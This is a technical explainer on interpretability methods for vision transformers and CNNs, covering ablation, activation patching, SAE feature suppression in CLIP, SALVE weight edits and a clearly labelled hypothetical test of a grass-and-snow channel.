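Ablation removes a channel's contribution and recomputes the later layers. The simplest version sets the activation to 0, but if the channel usually has an activation of 0.8, this also removes a constant that later layers adapted to during training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many images, so it removes only the variation between images.

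A channel may be important even if ablating it has little effect. Gandelsman and colleagues compared two ways of mean-ablating all the feed-forward channels in layer 9 of CLIP's ViT-B/32. When they replaced the activations and let the later layers respond, the model classified 52.3% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. When they replaced only the second-order contributions to the output, accuracy fell to 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which other parts of the model make up for a missing component.

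The first figure measures how the model behaves without the variation in these channels, which is the relevant measure for someone who wants to edit the model. The second measures how much the original output depended on one set of routes, with everything else fixed. No actual run of the model produces that combination of values, so 29.6% does not predict how an edited model would perform.

### Activation patching

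Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had for another image. The two images should differ only in the content under study, for example a wolf on snow and the same wolf on soil. If copying one channel's values from the snow image into the model's run on the soil image raises the wolf logit, the channel carries some of the snow's effect on that logit. The replacement values come from an actual image, so they are less artificial than zeros.

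Joseph reports in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that patching the class token's values in attention head 4 of layer 11 changed a ViT's prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". The head had collected information from patches showing the cat's ears and face. Joseph leaves open whether the head has the same effect on other images that contain cats and dogs. Because the head is so late in the network, few layers remain that could compensate for the change, while a channel in block 6 has more layers after it.

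The example uses Prisma, an open-source toolkit that lets researchers read and replace activations during a forward pass. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report that it supports more than 75 vision and video transformers and includes over 80 trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The same code can replace a head's output or a single feed-forward channel.

Tests with an SAE need an additional control. An SAE does not reproduce the model's activations exactly, so inserting its reconstruction changes the output even before any feature is ablated. Joseph and colleagues found that this sometimes reduced the model's loss, perhaps because the reconstruction removes noise. A researcher who ablates a feature in the reconstruction and sees an improvement might therefore attribute it to the ablation when the reconstruction caused it. To avoid this, the researcher can add the reconstruction error back.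 Ablating feature $k$ then changes the activation vector by exactly $-z_k\,u_k$, where $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $u_k$ is its direction.

### Suppressing SAE features in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested whether suppressing unwanted features improves classification. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP's ViT-B/32. For each unwanted cue, they set to zero the features that were more active on images with the cue than on images without it.

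In one test, CLIP had to classify photographs of celebrities by gender, with hair colour as a misleading cue. Another test, Waterbirds, uses images of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers report accuracy for the worst-performing group. They also tested typographic attacks, in which a written word misleads CLIP about the object in the photograph.

| Test | Suppressed cue | Before | After |
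|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | blond hair | 77.78% | 81.11% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | land or water background | 22.43% | 24.61% |
| RTA-100 | written words | 66% | 72% |
| PAINT | written words | 63% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | written words | 54% | 79% |

The published percentages fit worst groups of 180 test photographs for CelebA and 642 for Waterbirds, so the gains amount to only six and 14 more correct answers. Joseph and colleagues chose the best SAE for each layer, which could account for some of these small gains. One sign of a real effect is that CelebA's worst group improved in all 12 layers, while targeted ablation of the model's own coordinates left its accuracy at 77.78% in most of them, including the two with the best SAE results. With looser limits on the damage to other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86.67% for CelebA and 36.6%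 for Waterbirds.

Waterbirds is the closest of these tests to the wolf example. Suppressing background features helped a little, but the model still misclassified three quarters of the worst group. The selected features may have captured only part of the background, or other features may have replaced them. CLIP may also misclassify these birds for reasons unrelated to the background.

The evidence from typographic attacks is stronger. The researchers suppressed 495 of 49,152 features, about 1%, and ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. This supports the claim that CLIP uses information about written words carried by these features as a group, but it does not establish the role of any single feature.

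Joseph and colleagues also tested features one at a time, setting each to an activation of 150 across all patches and measuring how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 passed their threshold for a strong and focused effect. About 100 could move all the probability to one concept, as a "dragon" feature did for the word "dragon".

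Forcing a feature to an extreme value shows how it can affect predictions, much as an optimized image shows what can activate a channel, but the feature's role in ordinary photographs may be different. The researchers suggest that some features may appear ineffective because the extreme values are unlike anything the model normally processes. Ablating the feature on photographs that naturally activate it would better test its usual role.

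For comparison, they also steered individual coordinates of the model. Steering coordinates gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 concepts, while steering SAE features gave access to 550. A similar share of coordinates and features was steerable, so much of the difference comes from the SAE having more features than the model has coordinates. The coordinates also came from the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that SAE features are better than the hidden channels of the feed-forward layers.

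*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering the class token with an SAE improved CLIP's accuracy on three datasets with ViT-L/14, though by less than with the smaller ViT-B/16. The SAE had 128 features active at a time. When many features contribute to an accuracy gain, the gain does not confirm the label on any one of them.

### SALVE's weight edits

In *SALVE*, Flovik uses an SAE feature to edit the weights of the classification head permanently. Let $c_j$ be the contribution of the chosen feature to coordinate $j$ of the final activation vector. To suppress the feature, the edit changes the weight from coordinate $j$ to class $i$ to

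$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\; 1-\alpha|c_j|\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Using a plus sign inside the bracket strengthens the feature instead. On the ten-class version of ViT-B/16, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes largely unaffected.

This effect is very large, but the edit is less specific than the name "church feature" suggests. Applying it to every class is equivalent to shrinking the coordinates themselves. Suppose the feature has contributions of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 to three coordinates. With $\alpha = 3$, the multipliers are 0, 0.7 and 1, so the head can no longer use anything in the first coordinate, including other features stored there. Flovik also calculated the strength at which the target class's logit, excluding its bias, reaches zero. At that strength, a substantial share of the ViT's multipliers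 were zero. Repeating the edit with the same values of $|c_j|$ assigned to random coordinates would show how much of the effect depends on the feature's direction.

An edit can also disable a class without using an interpretable feature. Flovik adapted ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, to the head of a ResNet-18. The adapted method takes one example of the target class and changes the weights so that the class's logit for that example becomes −10. This also reduced the class's accuracy to nearly zero with little effect on the other classes. Disabling a class therefore does not by itself show that the feature's label is correct.

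Editing a "tower" feature in ResNet-18 is more informative because the effects were harder to predict. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, a difference that an optimized image of a tower would not have revealed. Flovik suggests that the feature is necessary for recognizing old, column-shaped pumps, whereas the model has other evidence for churches, such as stained glass.

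### *VITAL*'s small circuits

*VITAL* connects optimized images to class predictions without an intervention. For each of three classes, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to select the three highest-ranked channels in the last hidden layer. The researchers label these channels by their likely meaning: stripes and fur texture for zebras; ears, legs and fur of particular colours for dogs; and groups of fruit for pineapples. They call each set of three channels a small circuit, although a full circuit would also describe how components in different layers interact.

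In a network such as ResNet50, the last hidden layer feeds the classification head directly, so basic LRP assigns channel $j$ a relevance of $w_{cj}h_j$ for class $c$, where $h_j$ is the channel's activation and $w_{cj}$ is its weight in the class logit. Setting the channel to zero lowers the logit by exactly this amount, so an ablation would add little information about the logit itself. In earlier layers, or in the feed-forward layers of a ViT, relevance only estimates the effect of an ablation.

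The ranking also doesn't show that three channels are enough to produce the prediction. If they add 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to a zebra logit of 15, they account for about 15% of it. Relevance doesn't confirm the channels' labels either. *VITAL* treats the pineapple channels as a sign of overfitting to photographs with several fruits. To test this, a researcher could compare the pineapple logit on images of one fruit and of several, with and without those channels.

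### A worked test of the grass-and-snow channel

The following test and all its numbers are hypothetical. A researcher has seen the optimized image for a channel in block 6 of ViT-B/16 and suspects that the channel raises the wolf logit when grass and snow are visible.

The researcher collects 200 photographs of wolves on snowy grass and 200 of wolves elsewhere, none of which were used to select or label the channel. Before running the test, the researcher writes down the prediction that mean-ablating the channel should lower the wolf logit on the snowy photographs more than ablating each of at least 95 of 100 control channels would, and that it should have less effect on the other photographs.

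The ablation replaces the channel's activation at all 197 tokens with its average over 5,000 varied photographs. This changes each token's vector by $|a-\bar a|\,\|v\|$. The controls are 100 random channels from the same layer for which this quantity is similar on the snowy photographs. Without this matching, the target channel might have a larger effect only because its ablation changes the vectors more.

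| Ablated channel | Wolf logit, snowy grass | Wolf logit, elsewhere | Wolf minus husky, snowy grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass-and-snow channel | −0.60 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Average control | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Control with the largest fall | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

None of the 100 controls lowers the wolf logit on snowy grass as much as the target channel does. The p-value is therefore $1/101 \approx 0.01$, counting the target itself, as is usual in such tests. This assumes that the researcher chose the channel in advance. If the researcher had searched all 3,072 channels in the layer for the largest effect on these photographs, the controls would need an equivalent selection step. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) handle a similar problem in *IRIS*, which tests whether units in ViTs prefer stripes of a certain orientation. They select each unit's best result from five stripe frequencies,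 so they also select the best of five for every randomly shuffled version of the data.

The prediction was correct, but the last column shows that its importance is limited. Removing the channel lowers the wolf logit by 0.60 and the husky logit by 0.50. The odds of wolf relative to a class that the channel doesn't affect fall by a factor of $e^{0.6}\approx 1.8$, but the odds of wolf relative to husky fall by a factor of only 1.1. The channel provides evidence for animals that live in snow but barely helps the model distinguish wolves from huskies. If the model usually favours "wolf" by 3 logits, the ablation will change few predictions.

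To connect this effect to the snow, the researcher edits the 200 snowy photographs so that each wolf stands on bare soil in the same position. In the intact model, the wolf logit falls by 1.5 on average. The researcher then reruns the soil versions with the target channel's activations patched in from the snowy versions. The logit recovers by 0.5, so the channel can restore a third of the background's effect. Other channels must carry much of the rest. Since the edit removed both grass and snow, justifying the full label would require further edits that remove only one of them.

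The ablation could have had other outcomes, each of which calls for a different next step.

| Effect of ablating the channel | Likely explanation | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf logit falls equally on all wolf photographs | The channel matters, but the label is wrong or too narrow | Inspect the photographs with the largest falls |
| Wolf logit rises | The channel counts against wolves, perhaps in favour of another snowy class | Measure the logits of other classes |
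| Many unrelated logits fall | The ablation disrupts the model in general | Patch in values from similar photographs |
| No larger effect than the controls | The model doesn't use the channel, or other channels compensate | Ablate similar channels together |

The last outcome is the hardest to interpret. Suppose ten channels respond to snow, and ablating each one alone lowers the wolf logit by 0.02, the same as ablating an average control channel. If ablating all ten together lowers it by 1.4, while ablating ten matched controls together lowers it by only 0.2, the model uses the information about snow but stores it redundantly. A researcher who ran only the single-channel ablations would correctly find that no one channel was necessary, but might wrongly conclude that the snow did not matter.
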